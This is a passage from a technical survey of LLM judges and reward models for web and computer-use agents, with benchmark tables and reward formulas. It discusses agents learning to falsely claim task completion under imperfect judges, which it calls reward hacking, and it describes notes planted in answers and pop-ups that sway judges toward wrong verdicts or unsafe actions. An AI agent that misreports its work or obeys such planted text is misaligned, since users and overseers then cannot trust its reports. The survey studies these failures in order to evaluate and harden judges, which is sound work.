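Sometimes the judge overlooks part of the instruction. In one case, a user asks the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent finds the cereal, puts it in the cart and tells the user what it found. It never claims to have bought anything, but the judge states that it "identified and purchased" the cereal.

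The judge can also miss a wrong final action. In one task, which asks for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh, the agent brings up the time on the screen but then reports the task as impossible instead of giving the user the answer. The judge notes that the time was on the screen and marks the run as successful.

Written criteria might prevent some of these errors, especially the overlooked purchase. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses a judge based on the one from AgentRewardBench and adds any available hints about what counts as success to the user's goal.

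### Why a fuller view of the page did not help

A judge that sees both a screenshot and the page tree should have more evidence to check the agent's claims against. Lù and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini:

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7 | 73.9 |
| Page tree | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 |

The judge's precision was 2.4 points lower with both views than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracts the judge, but a difference this small could be sampling error.

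Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o mini makes little use of the final page, so a second view of it wouldn't help much. Hiding the page lowered precision by less than 4 points compared with the best condition, which suggests that the model bases most of its passes on the agent's actions and reasoning.

Wan and colleagues have stronger evidence that extra images can distract a judge. They always included the one screenshot that settled the verdict, then added others from the same run. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell as they added more screenshots. It did not fall when they added noise images that took up the same number of tokens, so the longer input was not the cause. The related screenshots seem to have drawn attention away from the one that mattered. But this experiment varied the number of screenshots, so it doesn't directly explain the result for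 a screenshot and a tree of the same page.

### Side effects and repetition

An agent can achieve its goal and still do harm, for example by buying the right product and two others. LLM judges are very poor at detecting such side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. They found side effects in about 6.5% of all runs, so a flagged run was hardly more likely to have them than a run picked at random.

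GPT-4o found 92% of the runs with side effects, but only by flagging more than three quarters of all runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer runs, but it found just 35% to 44% of the runs with side effects, and 14% of the runs it flagged had them. A developer can't rely on any of these judges alone to keep harmful runs out of a training set.

Repetition is much easier to detect because it is visible in the list of actions. GPT-4o with the page tree found 97% of the runs where the agent got stuck, with 80% precision. GPT-4o mini found fewer than half.

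### Newer judges on the same runs

Several later studies tested judges on AgentRewardBench. The next table compares their results, in percent, with those of the rules and the original GPT-4o judge.

| Judge | Runs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Full test | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, page tree | Full test | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | Full test | 82.0 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
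| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | Full test | 75.2 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| SeekJudge-9B | Full test | 74.2 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | Sample of 292 | 81.1 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | Sample of 292 | 89.3 | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sample of 292 | 88.9 | 34.8 | 50.0 |

WebJudge, from *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), reads only the actions and screenshots, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead it. With GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7%, about 4 points higher than the original GPT-4o judge's. This is consistent with agents' reasoning misleading judges, although the two designs also differ in other ways. With o4-mini, WebJudge had higher precision but found fewer than half of the successful runs, and it was slightly worse than the rules on both measures.

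SeekJudge, Wan and colleagues' system, tries to avoid distracting screenshots. It first writes a short text timeline of what each action did, then checks for gaps in the evidence and queries screenshots one at a time. It runs on an open model with 9 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues emphasise that its F1 score is 9.5 points higher than that of the rules, but the original GPT-4o judge was already 8.8 points ahead of the rules. SeekJudge's main advantages over that judge are its higher precision and small size.

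Subramanian (2026) tested the most recent models in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. The judges read shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the final page tree, but saw no screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest precision, at 89.3%, but it passed only about 56 runs, so the margin of error is about 8 points. The sample also leaves out AssistantBench, and its slightly higher share of successful runs (32%) makes high precision a little easier to achieve.

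These results don't show that the newer models are much better at telling success from failure. A judge can raise its precision by becoming stricter, and every 2026 model in the table from Subramanian's study rejected more successful runs than GPT-4o did. A judge that gives each run a score or probability can also look better or worse depending on the pass mark. At a pass mark of 0.5, a small model called Kev-4B had a higher F1 score (75.0%) than GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.5. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's pass mark until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell from 88% to 29%.

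Comparing recall at similar precision shows the progress more fairly. Wan and colleagues report SeekJudge's recall at other pass marks, and one of these works out to about 80% precision with 70% recall. GPT-5.6 has 81% precision and 65% recall, and the rules have 84% and 56%. So the best judges now come within a few points of the rules' precision while recognising more of the successful runs. A developer would need labelled runs from their own agent to find the right pass mark.

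Kev-4B is a decision model, which returns a probability for a question without writing any text. These models are cheap to run, and one, pplx-decider 1.2, told successful runs from failed ones about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But some are easy to manipulate. In a separate test on text answers, Subramanian inserted a note to the judge in the wrong answer. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of the correct verdicts, depending on the decision model, compared with at most 2.3% for the GPT-5.6 and Claude judges. A web page could contain a similar note, so developers should test whether such notes sway a decision model before using it on the open web.

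Side effects are still hard to detect. The GPT-5.6 and Claude judges had F1 scores between 27% and 34%, up from 13% for GPT-4o mini and about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sample contains only 19 runs with side effects, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Judging a step before the agent takes it

A verdict at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained a process reward model that scores possible actions before the agent chooses one. It works in three steps:

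1. It turns the user's instruction into a checklist of sub-goals.
2. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and marks each sub-goal "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".
3. It converts the probabilities of those marks into a score.

The score is an average over the checklist:

score = average of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

Suppose the checklist for the cereal task has four items: open the cereal category, find boxes with a character, choose the cheapest and complete the purchase. The agent proposes to add the right box to the cart. If the model is certain that the first three items are done, and gives the purchase an 80% chance of being in progress and a 20% chance of not being done, the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.85. The score accounts for the incomplete purchase, which the GPT-4o judge overlooked, but 0.85 is still high for a run that stops there. An average like this works better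 for choosing the next action than for deciding whether the task is finished.

Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on about 40,000 pairs of actions. In each pair, the chosen action is what a human expert did, and the rejected one comes from a language model. Some rejected actions may be reasonable alternatives, such as clicking a search box before typing in it, so the team used rules to remove as many of these as possible.

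In their test, WebRewardBench, a reward model must pick the expert's action from five candidates. The test has 707 items from Mind2Web, a collection of human browsing sessions, and 69 from WebArena. The table shows two measures in percent. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the expert's action comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, so random guessing scores about 46%. Whole-task accuracy is the share of tasks in which the model ranks the expert's action first at every step. The Mind2Web columns cover tasks from unfamiliar subject areas, and all the models read only text.

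| Reward model | Mind2Web: mean rank score | Mind2Web: whole task | WebArena: mean rank score | WebArena: whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no checklist | 45.4 | 0.8 | 34.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, checklist | 63.3 | 12.4 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o, no checklist | 59.8 | 3.3 | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 70.2 | 11.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 87.2 | 47.1 | 91.1 | 60.0 |
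| Web-Shepherd 8B | 91.3 | 61.2 | 97.8 | 85.0 |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o mini did no better than guessing. The checklist helped both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o rank actions, but they still rarely got a whole task right. Adding screenshots often lowered scores. GPT-4o's rank score on WebArena, for example, fell from 69.7% to 59.7%.

Web-Shepherd's lead is large, but its training pairs resemble the test pairs, since both compare an expert's action with a model's. It may therefore have partly learned to recognise how experts browse. The WebArena whole-task scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests they cover only 20 tasks.

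A test with working agents avoids the first problem. An agent built on GPT-4o mini proposed five actions at each step, and a reward model chose which one to carry out. On 165 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without a reward model, 24.2% with GPT-4o mini, given a checklist, as the reward model, and 34.5% with Web-Shepherd 8B. A poor reward model can be worse than none. With GPT-4o as the agent, using GPT-4o mini as the reward model lowered success from 31.5% to 26.7%, while Web-Shepherd raised it to 39.4%.

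If the runs with and without Web-Shepherd are treated as separate experiments, the gain for the weaker agent is between 1 and 21 points, and the gain for the stronger agent could be zero. The two gains are more convincing together because the smaller Web-Shepherd also helped both agents. The success rates come from rule-based scoring, so the true rates may be higher.

Kim and colleagues also trained a scalar version on the same data. It did worse, especially on WebArena, because it made little use of the checklist. Being good at judging web steps may not carry over to judging other agents, since reward models trained on web navigation did poorly at judging the tool calls in ToolPRMBench.

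Web-Shepherd's common errors include inventing sub-goals that the site doesn't support, such as using a filter that doesn't exist, and failing to predict what an action will do. It may give scrolling down a low score when the answer is just below the visible part of the page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses this second error by predicting the page each action would lead to and giving that prediction to the reward model. This improved the ranking of actions on WebPRMBench, a newer test with the same five-candidate format, and the resulting model did better than Web-Shepherd.

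## Judging agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent receives screenshots of a desktop or phone and responds with clicks, drags, swipes and keystrokes. Its judge usually gets the same screenshots, but not the text outline of the page that many judges of web agents get.

On a deliberately difficult 2026 set of agent runs, the best LLM judge gave the right verdict on 79%, almost as many as a human expert (81%). Judges are much worse at finding the steps where an agent went wrong. On the same set, every judge either missed more than half of the wrong steps or raised mostly false alarms.

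### What screenshots leave out

A long run can contain hundreds of screenshots. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent whole runs to LLM judges in single requests of up to about 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process them. Requests to Claude, Gemini and open models failed because of limits on size, number of images or context length.

The detail that decides the verdict may be visible in only one of these images. In an example from *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of judges on desktop runs, an agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters. The judge overlooked the mistake and passed the run.

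Some facts needed to judge an agent never appear on the screen. An agent that has to compress an image to under 600 KB in GIMP, an image editor, can succeed without the file size ever being visible. A script could check the size by reading the file.

A correct final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In one OSWorld-Pro task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

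### The judge's task, defined formally

The Youtu-Agent team, which created CUARewardBench, writes a run as a sequence:

run = (q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ)

Here q is the user's instruction, each o is a screenshot, each a is an action, and each r is the agent's reasoning for that action. The judge reads the sequence and labels the outcome 1 for success or 0 for failure, then labels each step 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is incorrect.

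A run succeeds if the final state matches the instruction and the agent has made no unwanted changes that someone would have to undo. A step is correct if it makes success more likely:

P(success after the step) > P(success before the step)

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, so annotators decide whether a step helped. The team mostly left out steps that made no difference, because people found them hard to identify reliably. It labelled only key steps, meaning those that were helpful but not obvious, or harmful but reasonable-looking. These are probably harder to judge than steps picked at random.

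The runs come from OSWorld, a widely used set of tasks in Ubuntu desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Annotators labelled 272 runs by seven agents, including 139 successful runs, and 346 steps, including 182 correct ones. The team excluded tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agents, and all runs of 25 steps or more, so the results provide little evidence about long runs.

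### Combining several verdicts

Of the seven open models in the study, GLM-4.5V was the best judge, but its results depended on the prompt. With a lenient prompt, the judge only has to say whether the agent completed the task. With a strict one, it also has to report redundant steps and the first error, so it rejects more runs over small flaws.

The table shows results in percent. Negative predictive value (NPV), the counterpart of precision, is the share of runs rejected by the judge that actually failed.

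| Judge | Precision | NPV | Recall | Accuracy | Runs without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V, lenient prompt | 76.8 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 82.0 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5V, strict prompt | 82.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 0 |
| Majority of three verdicts | 81.6 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 83.1 | 0 |
| Unanimous three verdicts | 89.8 | 93.3 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 94 |

The three verdicts come from GLM-4.5V with each prompt and from Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict one. A majority vote hardly improves accuracy. Requiring all three to agree raises precision and NPV, but leaves about a third of the runs without a verdict. These runs count as errors in the table's recall and accuracy figures.

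Unanimous voting separates easier runs from harder ones but doesn't correct any mistakes, because every unanimous verdict is one that GLM-4.5V also gave alone. Of the 178 unanimous verdicts, 163 were right, according to counts derived from the published percentages. On the other 94 runs, GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt was right only about 59% of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous verdicts gets more accurate labels but loses many of the difficult runs.

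The precision figures are higher than those for web agents partly because 51% of these runs succeeded, compared with 27% in AgentRewardBench. If only 27% had succeeded here and the error rates were the same, GLM-4.5V's precision under the strict prompt would fall from 83% to about 63%.

The team attributed 19 of the 53 GLM-4.5V mistakes it examined to faulty reasoning, 16 to misread screenshots, 9 to misunderstood actions and 8 to missing knowledge of the software. In one case, a user wanted larger text, but the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge passed the run, apparently because it did not distinguish Ubuntu's text-size setting from its separate magnification setting. Only one mistake, about a file size in GIMP, could not have been avoided using the screenshots alone.

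Training on a narrow set of tasks did not produce a good general judge. SE-WSM-7B, trained on runs of 43 Chrome tasks, judged 54.8% of the test runs correctly, compared with 59.6% for its base model.

### Finding the decisive screenshot

As Wan and colleagues added distracting screenshots, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. The extra images therefore made the judge more likely to pass failed runs.

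SeekJudge avoids this by dividing the work among four roles, all played by the same model:

1. **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
2. **Ground** identifies what the agent clicked, turning a pair of screen coordinates into the name of a button or field.
3. **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline and either gives its judgement or asks a question about one screenshot. It can do this for up to eight rounds.
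4. **Analyze** sees only that question and that screenshot, and answers in text.

In the strike-through example, Seek could generate the question "Does the line cover the last word?", and Analyze would need only one image to answer it. No SeekJudge request contains more than two screenshots. For a run with 52 images, its largest request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with about 80,000 for CUAJudge, which processes many screenshots together.

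### Accuracy across 177 applications

Wan and colleagues also created CUAStepBench, a set of 278 runs in 177 applications: 98 on Android, 75 on Windows, 43 on Ubuntu, 33 on macOS and 29 on the web. To find hard cases, the team ran SeekJudge with larger models on the candidate runs and kept the runs it could not confidently classify as either successes or failures.

The next table gives results in percent. The accuracy column and the last row are calculated from the published precision and recall.

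| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3 | 84.1 | 82.2 | 81 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 79 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 71 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 78.6 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 71 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 69 |
| Passing every run | 52.2 | 100 | 68.6 | 52 |

F1 is a poor guide here because a judge that passed every run would match CUAJudge and OS-Shepherd on F1 while being right only about half the time. SeekJudge-9B beats CUAJudge by almost 6 points on F1, but the two are equally accurate. SeekJudge passes more runs, both good and bad. A developer who needs clean training data would do better with CUAJudge at these settings, or SeekJudge with a higher pass mark.

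Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came close to the human expert, and with 278 runs the difference could easily be due to chance. It cost about a hundred times as much as the other judges. Its small part in the labelling may have helped its score slightly. Codex flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and after human review the team corrected 12 of them and dropped 7 disputed runs.

The expert judged each run once, from the same instruction, screenshots and actions that the LLM judges received. The expert's 81% accuracy therefore suggests that many of these runs are hard for anyone to judge from screenshots.

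### When a judge and a rule disagree

Rule-based labels can be wrong on the desktop as well as on the web. Wan and colleagues had Codex judge about 1,000 runs from OmniGUIRewardBench, a test set whose labels come from hand-written rules. Codex and the rules disagreed on 71 runs. A person rechecked those runs without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with Codex on 48 and with the rules on 23. Wan and colleagues also used SeekJudge instead of rules to train agents.

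The reviewer sided with the judge, Codex, on 68% of the disputed runs, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. But the disputed runs are only about 7% of the total. If the reviewer was right, the rules were wrong on at least 5% of all runs and Codex on at least 2%. The true rates could be higher, because nobody rechecked the runs on which Codex and the rules agreed. The rules still look much more reliable here than on AgentRewardBench, where they rejected almost half of the successful runs.

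### The agent at the login wall

Suppose an agent finds the product a user wants, but the shop requires a login to add it to the cart, and the agent has no password. The agent made no mistake, but the task is unfinished. A judge that gives a single reward must either penalise good work or count an unfinished task as a success.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use a case like this to argue for two separate rewards. The outcome reward is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 if not. The process reward measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances:

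process reward = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

Suppose the criteria give 4 points for finding the product, 2 for choosing the right size and 4 for adding it to the cart. The agent at the login wall gets all 10 points if it clearly reports the obstacle, so its process reward is 1, but its outcome reward is 0. If it had chosen the wrong size, its process reward would be 0.8.

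Agents don't lose points for obstacles outside their control, such as a sold-out product or a CAPTCHA, but they do lose points for giving up after one failed attempt or inventing information. When an instruction has alternatives, only the criteria that apply count. For example, if the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are no organic ones, only one of the two criteria counts.

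A verifier should deduct points for an early mistake only once, not again at every later step. In one run, the agent had to find who has the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the search that followed. The outcome is still a failure because the user got the wrong figure.

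The team's system, the Universal Verifier, writes the criteria before it sees the run, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Judging one typical run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a language model.

The process and outcome rewards often differ. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the verifier passed 63.5% of a GPT-5 agent's runs on process but 39.9% on outcome.

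### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested their system on CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. The benchmark contains only web tasks, all run by one small agent, Fara-7B. The team's own experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106.

The false positive rate in the table is the share of failed runs that a verifier passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Each cell shows the result for the internal set first, then the Browserbase set.

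| Verifier | Kappa on outcome | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

The Universal Verifier agreed most closely with people on both sets. The older verifiers produced fewer false positives when they ran on GPT-5.2 but still did worse than the Universal Verifier, which suggests that a verifier's design matters as well as its model.

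The 1% figure is probably too optimistic for new tasks, because the team used the internal set to guide its design over 32 rounds of changes. The Browserbase result is a better estimate. Its 8% false positive rate is a share of the failed runs, and only about 18 of the 106 runs succeeded, so even a few false passes make up a large share of all passes. The published figures imply that a little over 60% of the passed runs in this set had succeeded, compared with about 99% in the internal one.

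Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Among the Browserbase annotators, this was true only after they had read the verifier's verdict and reasons. They labelled each run before and after reading them. Their outcome agreement with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63, while their agreement with each other fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

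The annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected real oversights. For example, an agent was looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but overlooked a cheaper car in the results. The annotators may have made other changes because they trusted a confident explanation. A control group that read deliberately wrong explanations would show how often this happens.

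Agreement on process was lower, at 0.59 on the internal set and 0.43 on the Browserbase set. People also agreed less with each other about process than about outcome, so some of the disagreement comes from the question itself.

### Perception, planning and safety

A judge can also help an agent choose its next step. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,136 pairs of responses to a single step. The pairs cover websites, phones and desktops, as well as driving, Minecraft, household tasks and travel planning. Ten models wrote the responses. The team used three small models to remove pairs that were too easy, and three graduate students then removed pairs with wrong labels.

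The table shows accuracy in percent. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety: web | Safety: household | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4 | 69.6 | 23.5 | 51.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 17.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 71.2 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 57.9 |

The web safety scores are far below chance, even allowing for the small sample of 100 pairs. These pairs test whether a judge prefers a safe action when a pop-up on the page is designed to provoke an unsafe one. Selecting hard pairs may lower the scores, but it can't easily explain them, because the same judges did well on the planning pairs, which went through the same filter. A likely explanation is that the pop-up misleads the judge as well as the agent.

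All these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current judges. The pop-up test is still worth repeating with any judge that will read screens strangers can influence.

### Finding the wrong step

A judge often can't tell whether a step was right until later in the task. An agent that opens a settings menu may be on its way to the right option or may be lost, and the screenshot after the click looks the same either way.

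Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, therefore divide a run into groups of consecutive steps that serve the same subgoal. Their judge scores each step in the light of the later steps in its group, then scores the group's contribution to the whole task. The reward is the product:

step reward = score of the action × score of its group

If an agent renames a file efficiently, the action might score 0.8. But if renaming the file did not help with the user's task, the group might score 0.2, and the step reward would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

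This method matched 81.3% of the step labels in CUARewardBench with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The same model scored 67.3% and 70.8% with the two standard prompts, and GPT-5 scored 77.7% and 74.9% with those prompts. Replacing the flexible groups with fixed windows of five screenshots lowered accuracy to 73.7%. Shang and colleagues compared these designs on the same 346 steps they used for the final score, so 81.3% may be slightly high.

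The test of key steps has almost as many wrong steps as right ones, but errors are much rarer in whole runs. CUAStepBench labels all 5,634 steps in its runs, and only about 500 are wrong. The table shows how well judges found these wrong steps, in percent.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| Shang and colleagues' method | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 |
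| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |

These judges do much better than flagging steps at random, which would have a precision of about 9%, but more than half of the steps they flag contain no error. A developer could use them to find steps for a person to review, but a flag alone does not prove an error.

### Progress towards a subgoal

OSWorld-Pro divides the judge's task into more specific questions. It contains 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing earlier ones. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels, and each task took 5 to 20 hours to annotate.

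Wang and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-5.6 judges. The table compares the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an independent human reviewer. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers so that both count equally, even if one is rare.

| Question | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
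| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is almost as good as a person at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it finished. When judging whether whole subgoals were completed, it agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewer. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 91.2% and cost about $15 for all the tasks instead of $250.

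Feasibility is the clearest weakness. Annotators answered "no" for 15.3% of the feasibility labels, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 46 on this question. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "no" 9.7% of the time without reasoning and only 5.1% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, where it was more likely to overlook a real obstacle.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the question is partly subjective, because an option that seems to be missing may be hidden in an unopened menu, but people agreed on it well, with a kappa of 0.85. The weakness matters for any process reward that is meant not to penalize agents for obstacles outside their control. A judge that thinks a missing menu option exists would penalize an agent for correctly reporting that it could not continue.

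## What judging errors do to the agent being trained

A reward model's mistake can give a user one bad answer or, during training, teach an agent a bad habit. An agent can still learn from a reward model whose errors are random, though it needs more runs. But if the reward model tends to mark a particular kind of failure as a success, training makes that failure more common.

Benchmark accuracy is a much better predictor of how well a reward model picks among finished answers than of how well it works in training. Few studies have trained agents on different judges and compared the results. In one 2026 study, compared with agents trained on hand-written rules, agents trained on the best judge's scores did about 3 points better on test tasks, and agents trained with two other judges did about 2 points worse.

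### One mistake in three uses

Suppose an office agent has to filter a list of invoices by customer. It fails but reports that the filter is on, and the judge marks the run as a success.

In best-of-N sampling, a judging error may give the user the wrong list, but it doesn't change the agent. Extra attempts help only up to a point. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, and the judge passes 83% of the successes and 15% of the failures. If the system returns a random run from those the judge passed, or from all the runs if none passed, the user gets a success 44% of the time with two attempts, 59% with four and 68% with eight. The success rate can't rise above 70%, because only 70% of the passed runs are successes. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes on different attempts are unrelated. Best-of-N also requires a task the agent can safely repeat, since eight attempts to buy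 a ticket could produce eight tickets.

In rejection fine-tuning, a failed run that the judge passes joins the training set, and the agent learns to imitate its steps, including the false report of success. One such run among thousands does little harm, but if the judge passes hundreds, the agent learns to make false reports.

Small faults matter more in long tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical length of a run at 50 to 200 steps. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps will make at least one in about 40% of 50-step runs and 87% of 200-step runs. An agent trained by imitation can do even worse, because a mistake may take it to a screen that was not in its training runs, where further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the performance it loses to mistakes grows with the square of the run's length.

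In reinforcement learning, the judge's mistakes affect the runs that the agent produces next. The studies of computer-use agents below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task several times, usually eight, and each run gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge passes the false report about the invoices and fails the other seven runs, the agent becomes more likely to make false reports. The judge then passes some of those too, which reinforces the behavior further. If the judge wrongly passes all eight runs, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An error that adds the same amount to every score in a group also cancels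 out, as a language offset does.

### Random errors slow learning

A judge's errors are random in the relevant sense if its chance of passing a run depends only on whether the run succeeded. Let r be its recall and f its false positive rate, the share of failed runs that it passes. Then:

P(pass) = f + (r − f) × P(success)

With r = 0.83 and f = 0.15, a change in behaviour that raises the success rate by 10 points raises the pass rate by 6.8 points. Behaviour that succeeds more often still gets more reward, so the agent learns to succeed more often.

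Judging errors add noise, so the agent learns more slowly. Under GRPO, the agent needs roughly 1/φ² times as many runs to get as clear a signal as it would with a perfect judge, where φ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes. For this judge, φ is 0.65 when the agent succeeds 30% of the time, so the agent needs about 2.4 times as many runs. At a 10% success rate, φ falls to 0.49 and the agent needs about four times as many.

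### Systematic errors change what the agent learns

Real judges miss some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose the agent can either attempt a task or stop early and claim to have finished. Its real attempts succeed 30% of the time, and the judge above passes about 36% of them. If the same judge passes half of the false claims, a false claim earns an average reward of 0.50 and a real attempt earns 0.36, so training favours false claims even though they never complete the task.

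On harder tasks, false claims are more likely to get more reward than real attempts. When real attempts succeed 10% of the time, the judge passes 22% of them, so false claims get more reward on average if the judge passes more than 22% of those claims. At a 60% success rate, it would have to pass more than 56% of them.

Some runs happen to end in a false claim and receive a higher reward than the group average, so training makes runs like them more common. Researchers call this shift reward hacking. It can happen without the agent intending to deceive.

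A test on runs collected before training can easily miss the problem. If one run in a hundred ends in a false claim, accepting half of those claims raises a judge's false positive rate by only about half a percentage point. After training, such runs could be the majority.

Systematically rejecting successful runs also harms the agent. A judge that marks successful runs as failures whenever the agent uses keyboard shortcuts would train the agent to stop using them, even where they are the most reliable method.

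### Precision falls when tasks get harder

A judge with 83% recall and 70% precision, tested on an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, is similar to the GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench. A developer who plans to use it on harder tasks can't assume that 70% of the runs it passes will be successes there. The first step is to work out its false positive rate from the published figures. With s as the agent's success rate and p as the judge's precision:

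f = r × s × (1 − p) / (p × (1 − s)) = 0.83 × 0.30 × 0.30 / (0.70 × 0.70) ≈ 0.15

The precision at any other success rate is then:

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

The table applies this to 1,000 runs, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged.

| Agent's success rate | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 | 137 | 38% |
| 30% | 249 | 107 | 70% |
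| 60% | 498 | 61 | 89% |

If the agent succeeded on 10% of its runs, most of the runs this judge selected for training would be failures. To keep precision at 70%, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 15% to about 4%.

Recall and the false positive rate can also change with the task. Failures on hard tasks may be near misses that are difficult to spot, or they may be obvious because the agent made no progress. During training, a rising success rate should improve precision, but reward hacking raises the false positive rate, which lowers precision.

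One way to reduce false passes is to count a run as a success only if several verdicts all pass it. ZeroGUI, a method for training computer-use agents without human labels, uses this kind of unanimous voting. If three verdicts were independent, each with 83% recall and a 15% false positive rate, they would together pass 57% of successes and 0.4% of failures. If 10% of runs were successes, precision would rise from 38% with one verdict to 95% with three.

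In practice, verdicts share mistakes, so the gain from voting is smaller. On CUARewardBench, the unanimous vote cut the false positive rate from about 17% to 7% compared with the stricter single judge, but it also cut recall from 77% to 57%. If 10% of runs succeed, precision would rise from about 34% to 48%, so about half of the selected runs would still be failures. Voting helps least with systematic errors, because when one verdict is wrong, the others are likely to be wrong too.

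### Does benchmark accuracy predict results?

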